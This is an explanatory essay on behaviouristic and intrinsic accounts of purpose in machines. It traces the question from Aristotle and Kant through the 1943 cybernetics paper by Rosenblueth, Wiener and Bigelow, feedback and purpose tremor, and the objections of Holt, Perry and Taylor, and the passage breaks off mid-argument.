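# Behaviouristic and Intrinsic Accounts of Purpose in Machines

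## What it means to say that a machine has a purpose

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether a machine can have a purpose, and part of the disagreement is about what the word means. A clock has a purpose in the sense that someone built it to tell the time. A thermostat has a purpose in that sense too, but its activity also has something like an end point, because it switches the heating on when the room cools and off when the room is warm enough. A person looking for lost car keys was not built to find them, but she wants them, tries her coat and then the kitchen, and stops when she has them.

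Most people would say that the purpose of the search is the person's own and that timekeeping is a purpose of the clock's makers and owners. The thermostat is harder to classify because its activity resembles the search, yet somebody else chose the temperature. On a behaviouristic account, having a purpose consists in a pattern of relations between a thing's outputs, its inputs and its surroundings, so a thermostat that shows the pattern has a purpose whatever its history or materials. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which gives the best-known version of this account, treated purpose as a kind of observable behaviour. Critics of the paper replied that such a machine only serves people's purposes, and that having a purpose of one's own depends on something further, such as desires, a history or a life to maintain. If the critics are right, an observer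 could record everything a thing does and still not know whether it has a purpose of its own.

### Ends as causes

Teleology is explanation by ends or goals. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728 (von Glasersfeld, 1990, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*), but such explanations are far older. In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to the question of why something is so. A statue is what it is because of its bronze, its shape, the sculptor who made it, and what it is for. Later writers called the last the final cause. In Aristotle's example, "to be healthy" is a good answer to the question of why a man is walking.

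Health comes after the walk, so if health literally caused the walking, an effect would have come before its cause. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, described this idea as the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization" and called it a kind of superstition. Rosenblueth and colleagues blamed the same idea for teleology's bad reputation. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, the neuroscientist Yin writes that the dominant research paradigm still holds that causes precede effects and that future goals therefore cannot produce behaviour.

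The standard explanation of human purpose does not require a future event to cause a present action. A man walks for his health because he now has the thought of health and believes that walking brings it about. Kant gives a similar example in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). A house is the cause of the rent its owner collects, but the idea of the rent, which came before the rent itself, caused the owner to build the house. Von Glasersfeld adds that such ideas come from past experience. A jogger has learned that exercise improves health and expects it to do so again. A person hunting for her keys likewise starts from a memory of the keys and of the places where she tends to leave them.

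This solution covers only things capable of having ideas, whereas Aristotle also saw purpose where nobody is thinking. Swallows build nests, spiders spin webs, and plants send their roots down for nourishment, all without deliberation, and he thought it absurd to deny purpose for that reason alone. He argued that skilled craft involves no deliberation either, and wrote that if the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, it would produce ships by nature.

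Aristotle also stated the opposing case well. On this view, rain does not fall in order to make corn grow. Vapour rises, cools and comes down as water, and the corn grows as a result. Teeth may be no different. Sharp front teeth and broad molars may have come up without being for anything, and animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the others perished. Aristotle replied that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, which the results of chance do not, and that whatever is not coincidence must be for an end. This argument is weak, because plenty of things happen regularly without being for anything, and the sorting process he dismissed comes close, as von Glasersfeld remarks, to the theory of natural selection.

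Still, Aristotle's position does not obviously need causes that work backwards. He describes a natural thing as having a principle of change in it from the start, which leads to the same completion if nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* similarly describes nature as a goal-directed source of change. Von Glasersfeld is less charitable. He finds two notions of an end in Aristotle, a harmless one that fits the jogger and a cosmic one in which the whole world moves toward what is best, and he thinks the cosmic one is of no use to science.

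### Purposes from outside and purposes from within

Explaining purpose without backward causation still leaves open whose purpose a thing has. This question also goes back to Aristotle, who contrasted animals and plants with beds and coats. An animal has within itself a source of movement, growth and rest, but a bed, considered as a bed, does not. Aristotle borrowed an example from Antiphon, who said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

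A device can contain the cause of some of its own changes without containing, as Aristotle put it, the source of its own production. This is a reply of sorts to the objection that some artefacts, such as thermostats, change themselves. Aristotle's example was a doctor who cures himself. The doctor causes his own recovery, but only because the same man happens to be both doctor and patient; being a patient does not give anyone the art of medicine. Similarly, a thermostat contains its own switch, but the switch is there, and closes in the cold rather than the heat, because the thermostat's makers designed it that way.

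In *Organisms as Agents*, a history of attempts to understand living things on the model of machines, Nahas (2025) states the modern form of the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it. An organism appears to have an intrinsic purpose, because its own activity sustains its growth, survival and reproduction.

Kant stated the distinction most carefully. He first set aside mere usefulness, which is always relative to something else. Pines grow well on the sand that the sea left behind when it withdrew from northern lands, but nothing about the sand requires us to think it was put there for them. Grass is good for oxen, and oxen are good for people, but grass is a means only if the existence of people is itself an end, and observing nature cannot establish that. A natural purpose, Kant's term for a thing that is an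 end in its own right, must qualify as one when we consider it by itself.

In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant argues that a natural purpose must meet two conditions. First, its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, since no wheel in it makes sense alone. Second, the parts must produce one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form. A watch fails this condition because one wheel moves another but does not make it. A watch also does not replace a missing wheel, repair itself when it goes wrong, or produce other watches.

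A tree produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it takes in from outside into its own material. It also produces leaves that keep it alive, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. This is why Kant says that in an organism every part is reciprocally end and means.

The thermostat fails this test, as the watch does. It regulates a room's temperature, but it neither makes nor repairs its own sensor. A more accurate thermostat would be no closer to passing, because the test concerns how a thing comes to exist and keeps itself going, not how well it reaches a target.

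Kant called the principle of purpose in organisms regulative, meaning that it guides inquiry, rather than constitutive, which would mean that it describes what organisms are. He thought anatomists have to proceed as if every part of an animal had a purpose, because human beings cannot understand even a blade of grass through mechanical causes alone, though he allowed that a different kind of understanding might. Kant therefore supplies a criterion for intrinsic purpose without asserting that anything in nature meets it, and anyone who wants to assert that needs a separate argument.

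The word "intrinsically" can also mislead. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because its own performance is directed at a goal, unlike a gun's. Their phrase does not imply that the goal originates with the torpedo, let alone that the torpedo's parts produce one another.

### How a thermostat holds a temperature

What sets the thermostat apart from the clock is negative feedback. Suppose a householder turns the dial to 20 degrees. That setting is the reference value. A sensor reads the actual temperature, say 17 degrees, and the device compares the two. The difference is the error:

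error = reference value − sensor reading = 20 − 17 = 3

An error above zero closes a switch, and the boiler starts. As the room warms, the reading rises and the error shrinks. When the error reaches zero, the switch opens and the boiler stops. If somebody then opens a window, the reading drops, the error returns and the boiler starts again. The device needs no information about windows because it responds only to the error, whatever caused it.

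The feedback is negative because the result of the action comes back as an input that opposes further action of the same kind. If the wiring were reversed, so that heat switched the boiler on, each degree of warming would bring more warming, which is positive feedback. Real thermostats are a little less exact than the description suggests. They usually wait for a small gap between the actual and set temperatures before switching, since otherwise the boiler would start and stop all day. Radiators also stay hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the temperature drifts slightly past the set point and back. Negative feedback was already in use before the 1940s. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, points to the governors on nineteenth-century steam engines as well as to domestic thermostats, and credits the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and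 machines, with generalising the principle as far as possible.

The clock has no feedback loop that compares the position of its hands with the time of day, so if someone moves them ten minutes forward, it stays ten minutes fast until someone corrects it.

The loop also makes final causes much less mysterious. The 20 degrees that explains the boiler's activity is the current setting on a dial. As von Glasersfeld says, the goal is neither outside the mechanism nor in the future. Yin goes further and argues that linear causation does not apply at all to systems with negative feedback. This is right if linear causation means a one-way chain from stimulus to response, since the boiler's output changes the temperature that serves as its next input. But each cause in the loop still comes before its effect.

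A feedback loop can have the same structure whether its reference value comes from inside or outside the system. Von Glasersfeld notes that in artificial devices the user always sets this value, whereas a prisoner planning an escape sets his own. A diagram of the sensor, the comparison and the correction looks the same in both cases.

### Whole acts and muscle movements

The idea that purpose might be visible in behaviour came partly from psychology. Behaviourism, which took shape in the United States early in the twentieth century, replaced introspection with the study of what animals and people observably do. Its most famous advocate, John B. Watson, saw little need for the concept of purpose, but Nahas describes a group of American philosophers and psychologists, among them Edwin Holt, Ralph Barton Perry and Edward Tolman, who kept the concept and tried to locate purpose in behaviour itself.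 Whether it could be found there depended largely on the unit of study. "Molecular" behaviourism, which Tolman derided as "muscle twitchism", studied reflexes and muscular contractions, while "molar" behaviourism studied whole acts in their surroundings, such as going to the food.

A rat that has learned the way to a food box in a maze will swim there if an experimenter floods the maze. Von Glasersfeld takes this case from Gerd Sommerhoff, who concluded that a list of an animal's "responses" is really a list of its goals. The unit of description matters because running and swimming use different movements. They would appear as two unrelated performances in a record of muscle contractions, but as one in a record of whole acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly observed that a person who decides to drink lifts the glass to her mouth without choosing which muscles to contract, or in what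 order.

### What purpose is, how to detect it and whose it is

Nahas reconstructs a dispute about purpose that arose even among those who agreed to study whole acts. Tolman at first held that purpose is a feature of behaviour itself, and criticised the psychologist William McDougall for inferring it from behaviour. Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo then accused him of making the same inference without admitting it. By 1928 Tolman had conceded that he inferred purpose, but insisted that an inferred purpose was still objective and did not depend on introspected feelings.

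The concession may look like a detail, but it replaces an answer to one question with an answer to another. Disputes about purpose in machines regularly run three questions together:

1. What is purpose? It might be a pattern in behaviour, a state inside the thing, a product of its history, or a feature of how it maintains itself.
2. How can an observer detect it?
3. Whose purpose is it?

What purpose is can differ from the evidence we use to detect it. A doctor infers an infection from a fever without supposing that the fever is the infection. Similarly, someone may hold that purposes consist in desires while relying on behaviour as the best evidence of what other people desire. Purpose might also be nothing more than a pattern in behaviour and still be hard to detect, because the pattern includes what the thing would do in circumstances that never arise. For example, a working thermostat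 and a broken one behave alike in a room that happens to stay at 20 degrees all week.

Whether a machine's purpose is its own is a separate question. The fact that a householder chose the thermostat's setting is not enough to show that the thermostat has no purpose. A person who looks for the car keys because her husband asked her to still has the purpose of finding them, although the idea was his. If the thermostat is different, the difference must lie in something other than the goal having come from outside. Watching the heating will not reveal that difference, because an observer with a thermometer can work out the setting to within half a degree without learning anything about who chose it.

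## The 1943 definition of purpose as a kind of behaviour

The definition of purpose that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published in 1943 grew partly out of an attempt to help anti-aircraft gunners. A gunner in 1940 could follow a bomber across the sky, but he needed to know where it was going and could not ask the pilot. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bigelow was the engineer on his wartime project, and Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard Medical School.

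### From anti-aircraft fire to voluntary action

Wiener volunteered for war research in September 1940 and soon began work on what Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, calls a remarkably ambitious calculating device, meant to forecast the path of a zigzagging plane. A shell took 20 seconds or more to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the bomber would be when the shell arrived. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explains why he thought even a swerving plane might be predictable. A pilot who turns too sharply loses consciousness or breaks up his aircraft, the plane responds to its controls with a delay, and a pilot under fire tends to fall back on his training.

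The project had no enemy pilots to study, so Bigelow built a substitute, which Wiener describes in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942). Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to keep a second spot on top of it. Bigelow made the task too hard for anyone to do accurately. The control set the second spot's speed instead of its position, and it gave the operator's hand false sensations of movement. The apparatus forecast new runs well using statistics from earlier ones.

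On real flights, however, Wiener's method did no better overall than a far simpler one. He tried to predict two recorded courses 20 seconds ahead, counting a burst within 40 yards of the plane as a hit. His method scored 43 hits on one course and 48 on the other. The simpler method, which drew a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present one, scored 41 and 53. Wiener attributed most of the failure to the pilot's chance to change course while the shell was in the air.

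Galison nevertheless traces the 1943 account of purpose to this project. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), he argues that Wiener treated pilot and plane as one machine because he had no access to the cockpit. The calculation was the same whether a gust of wind, an unstable wing or a clumsy hand rocked the plane. Wiener then began to think of his own side's gunner in the same way, and eventually of people in general, until he saw intention as nothing but a self-correcting relation between input and output.

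This plausibly explains where the attitude came from, but the predictor itself had little to do with purpose. It extrapolated from statistical regularities in a plane's past positions, and nothing in it corresponded to a goal. The same method could forecast the drift of a weather balloon. It worked worst when a pilot did something plainly purposeful, such as turning to dodge the shells.

The idea of goals entered the work with feedback, and Wiener's account of this gives more weight to the people who steer and aim. He and Bigelow needed a mathematical description of gunners and pilots, and they concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary action. When someone picks up a pencil, her nervous system needs continual information about how far she still is from having it, and most of that information comes from sensation in her limbs. Some patients with syphilis of the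 nervous system lose this sensation and cannot pick up the pencil unless they can compensate, for example by watching their hands.

The definition also had philosophical precursors. Nahas points out that Wiener had taken courses at Harvard with Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, two of the philosophers who wanted to locate purpose in behaviour. In 1915 Holt imagined a swimming creature with a single light-sensitive spot that works a fin on the opposite side of its body. Light makes it turn in circles. If it has a second spot and a second fin, each side corrects the other and the creature swims toward the light. Holt thought only the two-finned creature was really behaving, because only its movement refers to something outside itself. Nahas admits that the evidence that Holt influenced Wiener is circumstantial, and in 1942 Wiener wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that "no behaviorist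 has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior."

### Behaviouristic study and functional study

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with two ways of studying an object. Behaviouristic study looks at the object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and at how this output relates to its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. Functional study looks at the object's structure, properties and internal organisation, and treats its dealings with its surroundings as incidental. An engineer who takes the cover off a thermostat to see how it works is doing functional study. (The term has nothing to do with the biological function of a heart or a wing.)

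"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" contrasts behaviouristic study with functional study, not with the intrinsic accounts of purpose that featured in the later debate. It does not treat functional study as mistaken, and predicts that such study will reveal "deep differences" between organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines mostly of metal. A television receiver of the time built up its image by scanning one point after another, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods side by side. Only the behaviouristic analysis is much the same for both. Even so, the paper allows that some kinds of behaviour may be found in only one group. For example, no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no known animal rolls on wheels.

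"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not reject intrinsic purpose, at least in name. It uses the word "intrinsic" in two ways. An object's "intrinsic organization" is what lies inside it, which behaviouristic study leaves out. The paper also calls the homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". A machine can therefore count as intrinsically purposeful under a method that ignores its intrinsic organisation. This seems contradictory only because of the unlucky choice of the same word for both.

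"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" explains the idea of an intrinsically purposeful machine by contrasting it with a clock, a gun and a roulette wheel. A clock's hands do not move toward any particular final condition. A soldier may use a gun for a definite purpose, but he can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's performance. The roulette wheel is the neatest case, because it serves the casino's purpose only if its own performance is purposeless and favours no number.

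Nahas objects that this use of "intrinsic" differs so much from the traditional one that it is unclear what extrinsic purpose would be. The examples partly answer this objection, since the casino's purpose for the wheel is extrinsic in the ordinary sense. However, they do not explain why the torpedo's goal should belong to the torpedo and not just to the navy, an objection the philosopher Hans Jonas later raised against cybernetics.

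### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour broadly, as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. They concede that this definition covers too much to be useful, so they divide behaviour into classes, then divide one of those classes, and continue in this way for four divisions in all. Their example of a cat chasing a mouse falls into the favoured class each time.

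Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its output. A cat moves using energy stored in its body, so its behaviour is active. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A bird's soaring flight is passive too, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" recognises purpose only within active behaviour. Strangely, this means that a bird soaring toward its nest has no purpose in doing so. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950.

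Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. Strictly speaking, the cat's goal is to be where the mouse is, and the mouse is the goal-object. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls all other active behaviour purposeless or random. "Random" does not suit the clock, whose performance the paper describes as orderly. The roulette wheel should strictly count as passive, since its energy comes from the croupier's hand. These problems would not have troubled Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow much, because they say openly that each of their divisions picks out one feature that interests them and leaves an "amorphous remainder".

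Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it as it happens. A cat chasing a mouse keeps watching it and changes direction when the mouse does. A snake striking at a frog cannot adjust in this way, because the strike is over before nerve impulses from the eye could pass through the central nervous system and change what the muscles do. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback. It therefore classes the snake's strike as purposeful but not teleological, although almost anyone else who used the word would have called the strike teleological because the snake strikes in order to catch the frog.

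The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Prediction requires an animal to distinguish at least two coordinates, one of time and one of space, so its senses limit what it can predict. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell informs it only about distance.

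Predictions also differ in order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it forecasts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Anti-aircraft fire is also second-order, while shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that rats and dogs probably cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of the gap between human beings and other mammals. They cite no experiments, and they attribute the limit to the organisation of the nervous system, which is a subject for functional study.

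"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that behaviour could be classified in other ways, such as by whether output is proportional to input or whether the behaviour is continuous. It gives two reasons for preferring its own classification, which are that it emphasizes prediction and purpose and that it applies to both machines and organisms. The second is less of a discovery than it may seem, because a classification that ignores what things are made of and how they work inside can hardly find a difference in either respect. The paper does show that the same descriptions of behaviour are informative about both groups, which was not guaranteed.

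### Where the definition strains

The definition depends heavily on the phrase "may be interpreted". A determined interpreter can find a goal in almost anything, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives no rule for limiting such interpretations. It acknowledges that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful.

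"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins its defence of the concept of purpose with human action. It says that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact", since a person who lifts a glass to drink selects the purpose, not the movements. Physiologists who stimulate the motor regions of the brain do not reproduce voluntary action, and the paper suggests that this is because the current activates the pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

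This may well be true, but it fits poorly with the behaviouristic method. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity, and awareness is neither an output nor an input. If the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact that a misplaced electrode can bypass, then purpose is something inside the person. On that view, behaviour is only evidence of purpose, because two identical arm movements could differ in whether a purpose lay behind them.

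On a more charitable reading, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" may use the human case only to show that talk of purpose is not always fanciful, before defining a broader notion that covers torpedoes. But then the certainty of the human case does not carry over to the torpedo. Nobody is aware of the torpedo's purpose in the way a person taking a drink is aware of hers, so the broader notion has to be justified by its usefulness.

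A second difficulty concerns feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later it describes purposeful behaviour without it. Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. In the first, every purposeful act requires feedback because some signal from the goal must set it off. In the second, only teleological acts involve feedback, because they alone receive signals that continue to adjust them. The surrounding sentences support this reading, since they describe signals from the goal as necessary "at some time". The snake example also fits it well, because the snake sees the frog and then strikes without further signals from it.

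The other example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not fit its classification. A machine is set to strike a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. It never receives a signal from the goal, and only the person who aimed it has seen the light. If that is enough to make the machine's behaviour purposeful, it is hard to see why a gun aimed at a target should be any different, yet "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies a gun as not intrinsically purposeful. Excluding the light-blind machine, admitting the aimed gun, or counting the person who aims as part of the system would each make the classification consistent. But the last gives up the claim that the purpose is the machine's own, and the text does not settle the choice.

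These problems barely affect the central examples, the torpedo and the cat, because signals from the target control their movement throughout. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleology better than it defines purpose, and remarks that the notion of teleology becomes more precise when restricted to behaviour controlled in this way.

### Overshoot and tremor

Feedback can also go wrong, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow drew their most concrete scientific proposal from this fact. A ship's steering engine that corrects too abruptly or too late makes the rudder overshoot. The correction in the other direction overshoots further, and the swings grow until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener recalls that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behave like this when they try to do something such as pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately said that they do. The condition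 is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

The 1943 paper describes such a patient. At rest he shows no obvious disorder. When someone asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings further and further from side to side as the glass nears it, and the water spills.

Some arithmetic, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, makes the comparison clearer. Suppose that the hand is a certain distance from where it should be, and that each correction removes *k* times this error:

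new error = old error − *k* × old error = (1 − *k*) × old error

If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the hand settles on its target. If *k* is 2.5, the same error becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, where a minus sign means the hand is on the other side of the target. Every correction is in the right direction but so large that it leaves a bigger error than before. The dividing line is *k* = 2, where the error alternates between 10 and −10 for ever. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the hand overshoots but still settles.

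Late corrections can cause oscillation even when they are a sensible size. With *k* = 1 and up-to-date information, a single correction removes the whole error. If each correction instead responds to the error one step earlier, an error that has stood at 10 for two steps goes to 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on without end. The hand reaches the target but moves off again because it is still correcting for its earlier position. A late enough correction therefore pushes the hand away from the target, which is roughly what Rosenblueth and colleagues mean when they write that poorly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies.

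They suggested, from the likeness between patient and machine, that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement. Later research has been fairly consistent with the likeness. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, found that patients respond to feedback with the same gain as healthy people (a normal *k* in the illustration), so their corrections are of normal strength but lag substantially more.

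The proposal about the cerebellum's main function has needed more revision. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* describes a leading hypothesis that the cerebellum helps to predict movement using internal models of the body and its surroundings. Such prediction lets the brain anticipate the effect of a command before sensory feedback arrives, which partly makes up for the delay. The 1943 proposal was a good guess for its time, though the people who made it had just spent two years working on prediction and had not thought of applying it to the cerebellum.

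The tremor also bears on how an observer could identify a purpose. The patient wants to drink but spills the water. An observer who took the actual result of his behaviour for its goal would have to conclude that he was trying to spill it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" identifies his goal from the request that he bring the glass to his mouth. In the parallel case of a machine that chases a moving light and misses, it identifies the goal by stipulating what the machine was for.

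In the series with *k* = 2.5, every correction still points back toward zero, so an observer could work out the target from the corrections even though the error keeps growing. The 1943 definition allows for this, since behaviour can be *directed* to a final condition that it never reaches, but it includes no method for telling the direction of behaviour from its result.

### Purpose and causality

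"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends with remarks on causality. Rosenblueth and colleagues complain that when scientists rejected backward causation, they also rejected the study of purpose. It is harder to interpret their next claim, that purposefulness, as they define it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They also deny that teleology conflicts with determinism. A torpedo can be both fully deterministic and teleological, because the opposite of teleological is non-teleological rather than deterministic.

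Nahas reasonably finds it very odd to claim that purpose is independent of causality. Saying that a goal is a final state, and therefore an effect and not a cause, would have been enough to avoid backward causation. He considers three readings of the claim.

Perhaps "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is referring here only to one-way causation, as opposed to the circular causation in a feedback loop. That reading would fit the torpedo. Nahas objects that the sentence is about purposefulness in general, which includes the snake's strike, and the strike involves no feedback loop.

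Or they may have meant that statements about purpose describe behaviour without explaining it. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh later took a similar view of the end-directedness of organisms. On this reading, "the torpedo is homing on the ship" summarises where the torpedo goes and helps us predict it, but the sensor and the rudder explain why it turns. This reading fits their claim that a study of purpose is useful if it "avoids problems of causality".

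Nahas himself favours the view that causality and purpose belong to different kinds of study. Causes appear when we examine an object functionally, and purposes when we examine it behaviouristically. On this view, asking how a future goal can cause a present movement mixes the two kinds of study, and the problem of backward causation disappears. His main evidence is the paper's closing sentence, which describes causality as a one-way "functional relationship" and teleology as concerned with behaviour instead. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since "functional relationship" may just be a mathematical term for one quantity's dependence on another.

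Whichever reading is right, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" already defines behaviouristic study in causal terms. An output is a change that the object *produces*, and an input is an event that *modifies* the object. Active behaviour differs from passive behaviour in where its energy comes from. Most importantly, negative feedback requires that the error control the movement. Suppose a torpedo with a dead sensor ran on a fixed course and happened to hit a ship that was taking evasive action. An observer might record the same track as for a working torpedo, but there would have been no feedback, because the ship's position would have made no difference to the torpedo's course.

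A weaker claim survives this objection. An observer can establish that a torpedo's course depends on a ship's position without knowing anything about the torpedo's internal mechanism, and without supposing that the future collision causes the steering. But she must know what the torpedo would have done had the ship turned the other way, and even a complete record of one run does not include that.

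## Which outcome is the goal, and what if the goal does not exist

An observer who watched a torpedo on many runs could establish that its course depends on where the ship is, but she would still have to decide which of its effects is its goal. A successful run takes the torpedo to the ship, but it also uses up fuel, churns the water and destroys the torpedo. In other cases, the goal does not exist. Alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, and people search drawers for things they have already thrown away. Both difficulties affect any account in which a goal is something in the surroundings, and both had been published by 1918.

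### Holt's creature and Perry's pin

Edwin Holt's *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915) made the relation to an outside object the central fact of psychology. Holt borrowed Freud's word "wish" for any course of action that a body carries out, or is prepared to carry out, toward something in its surroundings. He counted every purpose, "howsoever intellectual or indeed moral", as a wish in this sense. His simplest example was a small water animal with two light-sensitive spots and two fins, which steer it toward a light along the line where both spots receive equal light.

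Holt then added a third spot, which stops the animal when the water gets too hot. The animal no longer follows light into water that would kill it, and Holt counted two purposes, seeking light and avoiding scalding. He thought a bee was the same sort of creature, with several thousand reflexes instead of three.

He explained what is new here by comparing the animal with a rocket. We can understand what a rocket is doing by looking only inside it, at the powder and the shape of the chamber. Someone who looks only inside the animal will miss the essential point, which is that its movements depend on the light. If the light moves, the animal turns and follows it. Its activity is a "constant function" of something in its surroundings, just as the earth's orbit is a constant function of the position of the sun.

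The comparison with the earth weakens Holt's definition, because if a constant relation to an outside object were enough for purpose, the earth would have the purpose of circling the sun. Holt had only living things in mind, but he did not specify in his definition what they have that a planet lacks. It is also unclear which feature of the surroundings the animal's purpose concerns. The animal swims toward the lamp, and it also swims to keep its two spots equally bright. With one lamp, the same path does both. With two equal lamps side by side, it could keep the spots equally bright by heading for the dark water between the lamps, and it would reach neither.

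Ralph Barton Perry, who taught at Harvard alongside Holt, asked in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) what distinguishes a goal from a state that merely comes last. He considered a moving body that slows down and stops. The same law governs every stage of the slowing, so the body no more slows down in order to stop than in order to reach the crawl just before it. Rest seems special to us only because it is so unlike motion. Likewise, water does not cool in order to become ice. The 1943 paper later defined a goal as a final condition of a certain kind, but Perry had already shown that being final does not help make a condition a goal.

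He allowed that a thermostat does something the slowing body does not, because it makes up for disturbances. He wrote this as

E + R = C

where E is the action of the surroundings, R is the response and C is a constant result. If an open window takes three degrees off a room and the furnace puts three back, the changes add up to zero. A candle flame may look similar, since it regains its shape after a gust of wind, but it does so only because the gust has stopped. The flame did nothing to oppose it. Perry was also untroubled by the fact that people design thermostats. He called this accidental to the mechanism, which for all he could see might have originated in nature.

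Even so, Perry hesitated to call the thermostat purposive. In the formula, the disturbance varies independently and the response follows from it by a rule, so the furnace comes on because the room is cold, not because this will warm the room. For the second explanation to hold, he thought, the result itself would have to be the independent variable, so that the action occurs if it leads to the result and not otherwise. He agreed that calling the set temperature good and an open window bad would not be nonsense, but he preferred to reserve such words for behaviour that can be modified.

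In Perry's later articles, as Nahas explains them, having means and ends requires learning, which involves two kinds of "propensity". A higher propensity keeps the animal trying and settles what will count as success, while lower propensities are the particular actions it tries. A cat in a closed box might claw at the bars, push the lid and finally tread on a lever that opens the door. If the cat goes back to the lever next time because the lever worked, then treading on it has become a means and getting out is an end. A thermostat never gives up an action because it failed, so on this view it has neither means nor ends.

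The example of the missing pin comes from a 1918 article by Perry, which Nahas quotes. Someone hunting for a pin is not after any particular pin, and she can hunt just as well where there is none. Her search therefore cannot be a response to a pin in the way that the swimming animal responds to a lamp. Perry's solution was to call finding a pin the "hypothetical complement" of what she is doing. Finding a pin would complete her search as the right key would fit a lock, whether or not that key exists.

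Holt had a possible answer, since he had written that a purpose can be ready in the body and never carried out, much as music is there on a phonograph record that nobody plays. We blame a man who is prepared to lie nearly as much as one who lies. The searcher's body might likewise be set for picking up a pin whether or not there is one. But this "motor attitude", as Holt called it, is inside her, and he had just warned his readers that they would miss the point by looking inside. Nahas notes that Holt also allowed complex behaviour to concern a whole "situation" rather than one object. This helps somewhat with a purpose such as relieving poverty, but if there is no pin, there is no situation containing one either.

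Perry's account also relied on something inside the searcher. If the goal is not an object in the surroundings, an observer has to infer it from the behaviour and attribute it to a propensity of the searcher. Nahas complains that Perry never made clear what a propensity was, and that the word often stood in for "trying" or "agency". The psychologist Clark Hull attacked the idea in 1943, the same year that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow again located goals in the surroundings.

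### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought that the rise of cybernetics had given their essay an importance nobody saw at the time. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) examined its definitions. The essay defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly static object behaves if other things move around it. Its definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which appeared only once, unexplained. Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense, that two things stand in some mutual relationship. He later said that one difficulty he had raised was how to pick out the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly introducing human purposes.

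In steps, the objection goes roughly like this:

1. A goal is a final condition in which an object has reached a definite correlation with another object or event.
2. Things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.
3. Whatever a thing does, it ends up in mutual relationships with a great many other things.
4. So the definition supplies a great many goals, and an observer who names one of them must have chosen it on other grounds.

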